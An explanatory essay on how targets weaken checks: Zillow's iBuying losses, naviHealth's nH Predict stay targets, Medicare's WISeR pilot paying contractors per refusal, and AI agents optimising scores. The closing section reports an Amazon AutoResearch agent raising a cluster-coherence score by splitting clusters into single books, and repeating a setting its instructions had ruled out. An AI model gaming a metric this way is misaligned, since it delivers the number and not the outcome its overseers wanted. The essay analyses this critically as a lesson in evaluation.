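Zillow Offers opened in April 2018. Zillow made a cash offer to an owner who wanted to sell, carried out light repairs and resold the home a few months later. The industry calls this iBuying, short for "instant buying". To set the price, Zillow started with the Zestimate, the estimate of value it publishes for most American homes. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which investors filed against the company, describes the later steps. Staff adjusted the estimate, and software forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. After an inspection, Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer.

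Zillow aimed to make a small, dependable profit on each home at a very large scale. Parker and Putzier (2021), in the Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, report that it planned to make no more than 2% on a resale, so that owners would not feel cheated. It expected to earn most of its money from transaction fees and from services such as title insurance. It also publicly set itself a limit of keeping the return on each home, before interest, within two percentage points of break-even.

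A margin that thin pays only if the company handles many homes, so the chief executive, Rich Barton, set a target of 5,000 a month. According to a former employee quoted in the complaint, staff updated a dashboard daily that compared offers made, offers accepted and homes bought with the company's targets.

Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. iBuyers mostly buy homes that are not yet on the market, so the second figure is more relevant. It is more than three times the profit Zillow wanted. The staff and the extra software may have made the actual offers more accurate.

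### What happened in 2021

In early 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's software had forecast, so its offers were low and too few owners accepted them. Zillow made a return of 5.49% on the homes it sold in the first quarter, well above its guardrail, but it was behind on its target for purchases and losing ground to Opendoor, its largest rival. A senior manager called the situation "code red" in a meeting, according to one person who attended. Zillow then started a plan to catch up, which staff knew as Project Ketchup.

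Zillow raised its offers in the second quarter. Redfin, a smaller rival, had begun making more cautious offers in March, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Unsold at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| April to June | 3,805 | about 2,090 | 3,142 |
| July to September | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,790 |
| October to December | 8,594 | about 8,350 | about 10,030 |

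These are figures Zillow gave investors, as repeated in the complaint and Michigan Public (2021). The approximate ones are calculated from the others and the annual report's total of 15,436 homes sold.

In August Zillow told investors that its record purchases reflected better pricing models. Its second-quarter return of 5.76% seemed to support this, but the figure covered only homes Zillow had already sold, many of them bought before its offers went up. The guardrail was therefore a few months out of date, and Zillow was buying faster every month.

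On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new contracts and blamed a backlog of repairs. On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. In the third quarter it had written down the value of its homes by $304 million, and the division had lost $422 million before tax. Press reports put the write-downs at up to $569 million, which includes Zillow's highest estimate for the following quarter. Write-downs for the whole year were $407.9 million, according to the annual report.

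### What happened to the human checks

At first, local estate agents priced each home, Zillow compared their price with the algorithm's, and a second team in Seattle vetted the offer. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow cut back both checks to make offers faster. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022), the company began using the Zestimate itself as its first offer in some markets in February 2021, which removed the pricing expert from that step.

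Zillow still had more than 100 pricing analysts, who compared the algorithm's figures with recent sales of similar homes. Parker and Putzier report that this made overpaying less likely but made it harder to buy and sell many homes quickly and cheaply. Their anonymous sources said that the company then changed its system to raise the analysts' prices automatically. One of these increases, the "gross pricing overlay", could add as much as 7%.

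The complaint, which also cites unnamed former staff, gives more detail. One analyst said the addition appeared in his spreadsheet as a number he could not change. It affected about a tenth of offers at first and nine-tenths by September. He once priced a home at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000. Analysts complained on the company's chat system, but the team that ran the software insisted it was working properly. Another employee asked his superior whether Zillow was worried about overpaying, and the superior said the company was now willing to take more risk.

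So analysts were still reviewing homes, but their reviews no longer determined the price. An employer can also weaken a check by measuring reviewers against an algorithm, as in some reviews of Medicare coverage, but Zillow could raise the price after the review.

Most of this comes from people whose names are not public. The investors have a reason to choose damaging accounts, and their complaint quotes the Wall Street Journal, so the two sources are not fully independent. Zillow disputes the former employees' statements. The court let most of the claims go ahead in December 2022, but at that stage it had to treat the allegations as true. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

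The former employees also disagree about what the additions were for. The analyst believed they reflected the prices the software team expected in 60 to 90 days, which would make them a correction to a forecast that had been too low. Others describe them as a way to buy more homes.

A rough calculation suggests that both may be partly right. If Zillow was making 5.5% on each home, raising offers by 4% would have left it with about 1.5%, inside its guardrail. One former employee said the first increase was about 4%, and that by July the total averaged 7% to 8%. That would have produced a loss of around 2% even if the market had not changed. The first increase was therefore a reasonable correction, but the later ones made sense only if prices were about to rise even faster or Zillow was willing to lose money to gain market share.

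### Why a rising acceptance rate can mean overpaying

Owners choose which offers to accept, and they often know more about their homes than the software does. Karin and George Dorsett of Winter Springs, Florida, told the Wall Street Journal that local agents had suggested listing their house at $440,000, though it might sell for more. One broker would have charged 5%. Zillow had planned to make its money mainly from fees, but it offered the Dorsetts just over $450,000 with a fee of 0.1%, or about $450. They sold in July, and by November Zillow was asking $467,500 after three price cuts.

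When software offers too much for some houses and too little for others, owners tend to accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The buyer then overpays on average for the houses it gets, even if its estimates across all houses are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the most.

In an invented example, Zillow makes offers on 90 homes, each worth $300,000. Its estimate is $20,000 too low for 30 of them, correct for 30 and $20,000 too high for 30. Owners accept any offer of $300,000 or more. The table ignores fees and repairs.

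| Change to every offer | Offers accepted | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 lower | 30 (33%) | $0 | $0 |
| None | 60 (67%) | $10,000 | $600,000 |
| $20,000 higher | 90 (100%) | $20,000 | $1,800,000 |

Raising every offer by $20,000 increases purchases by half and triples the overpayment. A manager with a purchase target would see only the increase in purchases until the homes were resold.

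An organisation that knows what acceptance rate to expect for its offers can treat a much higher one as a reason to check its prices. Inman (2021), a property news site, summarises a Business Insider report in which an employee in Southern California said Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer. Executives had wanted 50% to 60%, and "no one pumped the brakes". A higher rate doesn't prove overpaying, because raising offers that are too low also brings in more sellers, and Zillow's offers were too low in early 2021.

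That figure comes from one anonymous person and apparently covers one region. Zillow (2021) told investors on a call that it had bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who had asked for an offer since the business began. The two figures probably count different groups of owners or different periods. The evidence that the rate was rising is stronger, since Zillow told investors in August that it had made rapid gains in turning requests into signed agreements.

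Zillow checked its offers against later sales of homes it had failed to buy. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer said that owners who turned Zillow down went on to sell for within 1% of its offer. This is little evidence about the homes that Zillow bought. In the invented example, with offers unchanged, the 30 owners who refuse would later sell for $20,000 more than Zillow offered, and an analyst who studied only them would conclude that Zillow should offer more.

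The offers that owners refused should usually be the low ones. If even those were about right, the accepted offers may already have been too high. This is only a warning sign, because owners also refuse for reasons other than price. Rapidly rising house prices would have hidden any overpayment for a while.

### Warnings outside the pricing model

Repairs were falling behind by June. A former employee quoted in the complaint said that about 300 homes were normally under repair in one south-eastern market. About 700 were waiting in June, and about 1,000 by September. Zillow had cut the rates it paid contractors and the amount of work it ordered on each home, partly so that it could deduct less for repairs from its offers to sellers. A contractor told Business Insider that Redfin paid $2.25 a foot for painting, while Zillow paid $1.35.

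Cheaper repairs also lowered the reported cost of each home, and in August Zillow told investors that its savings on repairing, holding and selling homes were "largely durable". Meanwhile, some contractors were refusing Zillow's jobs. According to another former employee, they had to give a reason, so the company had their reasons on file.

Zillow had to pay to hold homes while they waited for repairs. Bloomberg Businessweek's analysis of property records found that the median time Zillow held a home rose from about 50 days for homes sold in March to 84 days for those sold in October. One employee put the cost of holding a home at $225 a day. At that rate, the extra 34 days cost about $7,650 per home. That was 2% of Zillow's average selling price, as much as it had hoped to make on a resale.

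People outside the company could see the overpayment in public listings. On 4 October analysts at RBC Capital Markets warned that price cuts in Phoenix suggested Zillow had paid too much for many of its homes. KeyBanc, another financial firm, examined hundreds of Zillow's listings that month and found that two-thirds had asking prices below what Zillow had paid, by an average of 4.5%. The listings were an independent measure of outcomes, but they came late because Zillow had to buy and repair a home before listing it.

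The backlog was an earlier warning. One former employee recalled that when staff asked about it on a call in July or August, Barton mentioned slowing or stopping purchases. Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and paused buying in October.

### The market or the missing checks

Barton said Zillow closed the business because nobody could forecast house prices accurately enough. It had gone from a return of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. He told investors that the company could have blamed exceptional events and adjusted its models, but that it would be naive to expect no more surprises. To succeed, the business would also have had to grow to at least ten times its size, which would have multiplied the losses from any future error. Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) still called the closure the right decision.

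There is good evidence for part of this. The software's first big error, in early 2021, was in the opposite direction and came before most of the additions. The rest of the industry suffered too. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* (2021) shows that the median markup on homes resold by the four largest iBuyers fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. However, Zillow bought more than a third of the homes these companies acquired in the third quarter, so its own prices probably pulled the figure down.

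But an unpredictable market explains only the loss on each home. The total loss also depends on how many homes Zillow held when price growth slowed, and Zillow chose to expand so quickly that its unsold stock grew almost sevenfold between March and September. Its annual report says it paid too much "unintentionally". It may not have meant to overpay, but if the former staff are right, it deliberately raised its offers above its own estimates.

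It is harder to say what the analysts would have prevented. They relied on recent sales, which lag behind the market, so their prices were probably also too low in early 2021. The former analyst said that whenever he reviewed homes that had failed to sell, he found they would have sold at his price. But he was judging his own work, and Zillow rated him on his accuracy. Several anonymous accounts agree that the growth target weakened the checks, which is fairly strong evidence for testimony of this kind. There is much less evidence that the old checks would have made the business profitable.

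Mike DelPrete, a property-technology specialist at the University of Colorado Boulder, found that the median price Zillow paid for homes in Phoenix rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September. By then, competitors in the same market had begun to reduce their purchases and prices, while Zillow was paying $65,000 more than the median home price. Some of that difference may be because Zillow bought larger homes.

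Offerpad credited the people in its local networks, who supply up-to-date details about each market. Opendoor said that it had designed its model to respond to changes in prices, including seasonal ones. Both companies were defending their business after a competitor had failed, and both reported net losses that quarter. Their experience suggests that a company could detect the slowdown and lower its offers in time to limit the damage, but it doesn't show whether people or software detected it first.

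## Medicare coverage reviews tied to predictions and savings

Zillow added money to its analysts' prices after they had finished their reviews. NaviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home stays for health insurers, instead pressured the reviewers by scoring them on how closely patients' stays matched an algorithm's prediction. In January 2026 the federal government began a pilot in which private companies use AI to review requests for treatment and earn a share of the money saved by their refusals.

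Both arrangements concern Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers, who must cover the same services. The government caps these insurers' profits, but an insurer that also owns care providers can earn more by moving patients to those providers.

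### How nH Predict produced a discharge date

People recovering from an operation or a serious illness often go from the hospital to a nursing home for a few weeks of nursing and therapy. After a three-day hospital stay, traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days. For decades, many nursing homes kept patients as long as they could, sometimes billing for unnecessary care, and many experts think these patients are often better off at home. Getting people home as soon as it is safe is a reasonable goal, but safety is harder to measure than length of stay.

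Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a series for the health news site STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe how naviHealth estimated those days. A case manager entered a patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation into a program called nH Predict, and answered questions about what the patient could do, such as eat with a spoon or understand a newspaper. The program compared the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and estimated a length of stay and a discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated 17 days.

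The case manager then gathered the medical records and either pressed for more care or recommended stopping payment. One of naviHealth's physician reviewers made the final decision. The insurer, such as UnitedHealthcare or Humana, paid or stopped paying accordingly, and the patient could appeal.

The length of past stays is a weak guide to how long patients need to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the hospital programme that used cost as a measure of illness, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether a patient has family to help, a home they can get around in and enough money to pay the bills. If patients left early because their insurance ran out, the program learned to predict that similar patients need fewer days. Ross and Herman found no published study of nH Predict's accuracy, and naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed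 test that compared the program's discharge dates with what happened to patients.

### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that they had found nH Predict useful, but that managers began to treat its estimate as a deadline after the sale. Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth wanted case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%.

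The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If nH Predict predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays had to total no more than 101 days to meet it. Former staff said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late.

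The 2023 total included "short stays", where a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. Suppose each of the ten patients has ten days, and one goes back to hospital after two. The other nine can share the eight unused days without pushing the case manager over the limit. Ross and Herman don't report that anyone exploited this, but a failed recovery should not improve a measure of timely recovery.

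In 2021, NaviHealth employees in at least two states complained that physician reviewers were ending payment for patients whom case managers had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care and traditional Medicare would cover in a nursing home. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told staff to keep documenting their cases. NaviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, a patient assistance group, cautioned that it is hard to say whether such refusals broke the law without knowing every detail.

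The supermarket managers' repeated changes to stock orders led researchers to a fault in the software. At naviHealth, former employees said, when an employee repeatedly requested longer stays, managers asked whether that employee needed retraining. A training document told case managers that if a nurse objected that a patient was unsafe to leave, they should explain that the projection came from similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

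### Why agreement cannot test a prediction

An invented example shows how the target affects the evidence. The program predicts 17 days for each of three patients, and the case manager has to keep their combined days within 1% of the predicted total.

| Invented example | Days predicted | Days needed | Days paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Patient B | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Patient C | 17 | 28 | 22 |
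| Total | 51 | 57 | 51 |

The case manager meets the target by cutting six days from the patient who needs the most care, and the company's report shows a perfect match between prediction and result. The report would show the same match if the patients had needed exactly 51 days, so the match isn't evidence that the program was accurate. If naviHealth adds these stays to its database, later predictions will also come out too short.

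To test the program, the company would have to stop using its predictions as targets for at least some patients. It could hide the predictions from randomly chosen case managers, then compare how often their patients and other managers' patients fell at home or returned to hospital. Insurers already hold much of the data because they pay for later hospital stays. Case managers said they didn't always know how patients fared after leaving. In 2022 Optum staff reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% on the average episode of care, but that saving could come from removing waste or from sending people home too early.

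### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide to help families and care providers plan, and that its medical directors decide coverage using Medicare's rules. A spokesperson said the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The company also said naviHealth does not give employees incentives to deny care.

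A physician may well have signed every refusal, but the target could still have affected which patients case managers recommended for refusal, or how hard they argued for the others. The internal documents are strong evidence that the target existed. The evidence that it changed decisions comes mostly from a small number of former employees, several of them anonymous.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the model in place of medical professionals and knew that it had "a 90% error rate". In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let claims for breach of contract go ahead, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices.

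In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its documents analysing nH Predict, along with the performance reviews and pay records of case managers and medical directors. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that the judge refused the families' request for the program's source code. The pay records matter more to the question of the target because they could show whether agreeing with the program affected what these employees earned.

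The families' August filing, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), opposed a late attempt by UnitedHealth to add a new defence. The company filed a revised answer on 4 September. According to the newest accounts, from October, the court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action, and no trial has tested the allegations.

### What a successful appeal shows

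The complaint's 90% figure is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were later reversed, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. A parallel suit against Humana over the same program, the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), gives the same 0.2% figure and cites its source, a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. The Humana complaint alleges a reversal rate of over 90% "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but may not yet be able to prove.

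Even if both figures were exact, we could learn little from them about how often refusals are wrong. Out of 10,000 refusals, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

Two hypothetical insurers can have the same reversal rate but very different records. Each denies 1,000 requests, and appeals always reach the right answer.

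| Invented example | Insurer that is usually right | Insurer that is usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong refusals that patients appeal | 160 (80%) | 162 (18%) |
| Correct refusals that patients appeal | 16 (2%) | 18 (18%) |
| Total appeals | 176 | 180 |
| Appeals that succeed | 91% | 90% |

The first insurer's patients know when they have a good case, but whether the second's patients appeal depends on things unrelated to the merits, such as whether a relative has time to help. Dolores Millam, a Wisconsin woman with a broken leg, lost her first two appeals after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home. A judge then ordered the insurer to cover the whole stay, which had cost almost $40,000. Her daughter estimated that she had made 100 phone calls. Patients who are very ill or have no family may be the least able to appeal, even when the refusal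 was plainly wrong.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspectors (HHS OIG), gives better figures for requests to enter a nursing home, based on 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all refusals. Nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14%, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals.

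These figures cover admissions, whereas the lawsuits are about ending stays. A doctor may also send better records with an appeal, so a reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless. Still, a reversal rate of 95% is a strong reason to examine the first review. Independent clinicians could do this directly by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

HHS OIG also found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Examining a single refusal would not have revealed this gap. Ross and Herman had reported that until November 2023, naviHealth barred its front-line reviewers from approving requests from most of these residents. Those requests went to physicians, who almost always refused them, according to a current and a former employee. NaviHealth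 said that these cases were complex enough to need a physician. The 2024 figures suggest that a large gap remained after the company lifted the restriction, though they cover other insurers too.

According to former employees, naviHealth's managers treated appeals as a cost. A supervisor showed staff that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in early 2023. Lynch said a supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often and asked whether she was finding out why. Another former case manager said that when a patient won, she was told to request new medical records at once so the review could restart, and that another refusal nearly always followed. NaviHealth said that it asks about appeals to improve its service, and that a second refusal may follow once a problem such as a missing wheelchair ramp has been solved. If managers judge staff by how many of their patients appeal,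 the number can fall because staff discourage appeals, and the company then loses its best warning of bad decisions.

### How the WISeR pilot pays its contractors

The government's pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers traditional Medicare patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Traditional Medicare rarely required approval in advance. For certain services, doctors in these states must now either request it or have a contractor review the claim after treatment, before Medicare pays. These services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which cover wounds that won't heal.

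Each state has one contractor, a technology company that uses AI alongside its own clinicians. The contractor earns money only when it refuses. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the formula for each refused request:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − WISeR discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare spent in that state on a visit that included the service, usually over the previous 12 months. It excludes the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The discount keeps the new contractor from taking credit for savings Medicare was already making. eBay's managers made no such adjustment when they credited adverts with sales. The quality multiplier is 100% for a contractor that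 earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

| Invented example | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | $2,000 |
| After a 10% discount | $1,800 |
| Contractor's 25% share | $450 |
| After a 95% quality multiplier | $427.50 |

If the contractor approves the same request, it earns nothing and still has to pay for the review. CMS's actuary warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. By contrast, Medicare covers its regular claims contractors' review costs.

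The benchmark may also overstate the saving. The formula counts a refused service as money saved whatever the patient does next, but a patient who can't have an injection may have an operation or more physiotherapy instead, and Medicare may pay for that.

### The safeguards and naviHealth's failures

CMS sets out several protections against wrong refusals in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

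In WISeR, a licensed clinician must review every refusal. NaviHealth also had physicians make the final decision, and that did not protect the patients on intravenous antibiotics. The value of the review depends on whether clinicians read the records and whether their employer, which in WISeR profits from refusals, lets them disagree. Early figures from Texas are encouraging. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, rising to 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had failed at the first stage. They were clearly not just confirming the first result, but the figures also suggest that the first stage turned down many valid requests.

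CMS audits contractors' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules. This improves on naviHealth's target because the standard comes from outside the contractor's own software. But the financial penalty for a low quality score is small. Suppose one contractor has a top score and correctly refuses 1,000 requests at $450 each, earning $450,000. Another has the lowest score and earns $405 for each refusal. If it makes the same 1,000 refusals plus 112 wrong ones that nobody reverses, it earns $450,360, more than the better contractor. CMS can also withhold payment entirely or remove a contractor from the pilot, so the deterrent depends on whether CMS is willing to use those powers.

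A contractor can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. It pays for each new review and loses the payment if it approves a resubmission. This removes the reason to refuse the same patient week after week, as naviHealth allegedly did. The protection lasts 120 days. After that, CMS treats a request as new, so a second refusal can earn a second payment. If the contractor approves the later request instead, the guide's rules appear to let it keep the payment for the first refusal. The contractor can therefore earn money from a patient who gives up for four months and then tries again, even if the patient was always entitled to the treatment.

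Contractors also lose their payment if an appeal succeeds. To appeal, a doctor must first give the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim refused, so somebody risks having to pay for it. Resubmitting the request is easier, and the doctor can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. If doctors challenged 18% of refusals, the share that patients appealed in the inspectors' nursing-home figures, the contractor would keep its payment for at least 82% of them, whether or not those refusals were right.

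CMS has added an exemption for doctors who make at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved. It should spare reliable doctors a lot of paperwork. But the contractor earns nothing from exempt doctors, and its decisions determine who qualifies. Two unjustified refusals in ten requests are enough to keep a doctor under review.

### Delays and refusals in the first year

Much of what outsiders know about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS in March 2026 for records about WISeR. The documents, which CMS has released in stages, show that contractors often missed the three-day limit for decisions and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved.

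CMS noticed some of these problems quickly. Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the pilot's guidance. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems and a rushed start.

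Innovaccer, in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. An approval rate can therefore be high because a contractor isn't reviewing requests, or low because it refuses valid ones, so the rate is hard to interpret without an independent check of the decisions.

Delay can hurt patients even when their care is eventually approved. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington with severe back pain, waited three weeks for a refusal and another four for approval of a steroid injection, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Under the rules, the contractor receives no payment if a request is approved on resubmission within 120 days, but that does not undo Edgerly's seven weeks of pain. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking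 four to eight weeks just to be approved. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous." Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect comes from researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University, who compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused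 the fall.

Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A fall of this size would count as success if the pilot were judged by spending, but to judge it by its mission, CMS would need to know what happened to the patients who went without care. Hospital records, which helped in the Colorado child-protection trial, could show whether emergency visits for pain or infected wounds rose in the six states.

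### CMS's case and the attempts to stop the pilot

CMS has good reason to look for waste. Its *WISeR Model RFA*, which invites companies to apply, cites an estimate that wasteful care makes up 25% of health spending. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which rewards doctors for doing more. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. Inspectors had reported suspicious billing and several cases of fraud. CMS stresses that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and only checks earlier whether care meets them.

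Most of the growth in spending on skin substitutes came from higher prices, though, and reviewing requests does not lower prices. In January 2026 CMS introduced a fixed national rate for these products and expects it to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. KFF therefore expected WISeR itself to have a modest effect in its first year. CMS also cites Medicare Advantage insurers as proof that advanced technology can reduce waste through advance approval. That example is less reassuring because inspectors found that those insurers reversed 95% of the nursing-home refusals that patients appealed.

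In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. That finding allowed opponents to seek a fast-track vote to repeal the pilot, but in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up the resolution. In June a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the spending bill containing it later stalled. EFF's lawsuit seeks records and does not ask the court to halt the pilot, as Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* notes. Temporary government funding expires on 11 December 2026, giving opponents another chance to attach a ban to a spending bill.

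## AI agents that are given a number to improve

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit files, run programs and use the results to choose its next step. An agent working towards a score can try a change, measure the result and try another within minutes, and it may continue all night. By comparison, the companies in the WISeR pilot can adjust to their payment formula over months, and CMS can write to one whose refusals look wrong.

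AutoResearch, a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a simple example. A language model edits a program that trains another AI model. The script runs the program and tests the trained model on data kept out of training. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise drops it and tries something else. Karpathy's own experiments took five minutes each.

### How Amazon's book clusters became too fine

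Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks of running this loop on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments on two systems. One system sorted millions of books into a hierarchy by giving each book a series of codes. Books with the same first code fall into one broad cluster, and books that also share a second code fall into a finer one. The agent's job was to raise a number called weighted coherence:

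weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of books in the same cluster at the first three levels. Sorting the books at random gave 0.26, and engineers who spent two or three days on the system reached 0.348. The agent soon reached 0.691.

As part of its method, the agent increased the number of codes. More codes make smaller clusters, and the books in a small cluster are more alike. At the deeper levels, clusters shrank until they held a single book, and the hierarchy became unusable.

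An invented example shows why the score kept rising. Eight books are split between two genres, and each genre has two authors with two books each. The similarity is 0.9 between books by the same author, 0.6 between books by different authors in the same genre, and 0.2 between books in different genres.

| Invented example | Average similarity | Other books in each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.41 | 7 |
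| Two clusters, by genre | 0.70 | 3 |
| Four clusters, by author | 0.90 | 1 |
| Eight clusters of one book | 1.00, if a book counts as identical to itself | 0 |

A customer who likes one of these books gets the most useful suggestions from the second row, but each further split raises the score.

People found the problem by examining the results between runs. They also had secondary measures, including the typical cluster size and the share of clusters with only one book. Chandran and colleagues call this failure "metric fixation", in which the agent faithfully optimises the number but never checks whether it is the right one.

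The agent could not edit the code that calculated the score. Chandran and colleagues present this as a protection against gaming, but it only prevents tampering with the measurement. The coherence figures were correct, and the agent had raised them by changing the clusters in a way nobody wanted.

### What the added limits achieved

The team limited the number of levels in the hierarchy and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. They also explained in the agent's instructions why each measure mattered, and required each cluster to contain only one genre as far as possible.

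These measures blocked the shortcut. When the team switched to data that described only the books' content, the best score fell from 0.692 to 0.633, and the genre requirement kept the agent from recovering the loss by adding codes. People then chose to add data on customers' behaviour to the content data, and the agent reached 0.735, its best result.

Chandran and colleagues had three criteria for a usable hierarchy (coherence, genre purity and median cluster size), and no version met all three in 15 runs and more than 150 experiments. They conclude that the criteria conflict and that more tuning would not help. They are probably right, though the search was less thorough than it sounds. About a third of the experiments were wasted, and the agent tried one training setting at least six times even though its instructions said that setting had failed. The team stopped looking for a better setting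 and designed a separate processing step outside the model.

The agent's gains may also shrink in use. On Amazon's other system, the score was how often the six most similar books included the one a customer bought next. The agent reached 6.90%, 1.82 times the engineers' 3.79%, but that was its best result on 11 test dates. Its average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' score. Part of the best result was luck, as with any top score. Chandran and colleagues report both figures and say they have not yet checked either system's score against what customers do, though trials with customers were under way.

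### Failures that the dashboards missed

At Amazon, the people who ran the agent could inspect its clusters before any customer saw them, but the team responsible for a system already in use may see only its own dashboard. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven failures in large automated systems whose usual measures looked healthy, five of which follow.

| What the usual measures showed | What was really happening | What exposed it |
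|---|---|---|
| Steady accuracy and click rate | Recommendations became repetitive | Shorter sessions, people giving up on scrolling, then an audit of variety |
| Rising click rate, steady accuracy | A ranking system favoured sensational, low-value items | Falling retention and internal reviews |
| No errors in the logs | A customer-profile service was timing out, and the system filled the gaps with old or default data | Comparing the service's slow periods with shifts in approvals |
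| Response times within the limit | Under heavy load, the system skipped data it needed | Comparing slow periods with sales, acceptance and override rates |
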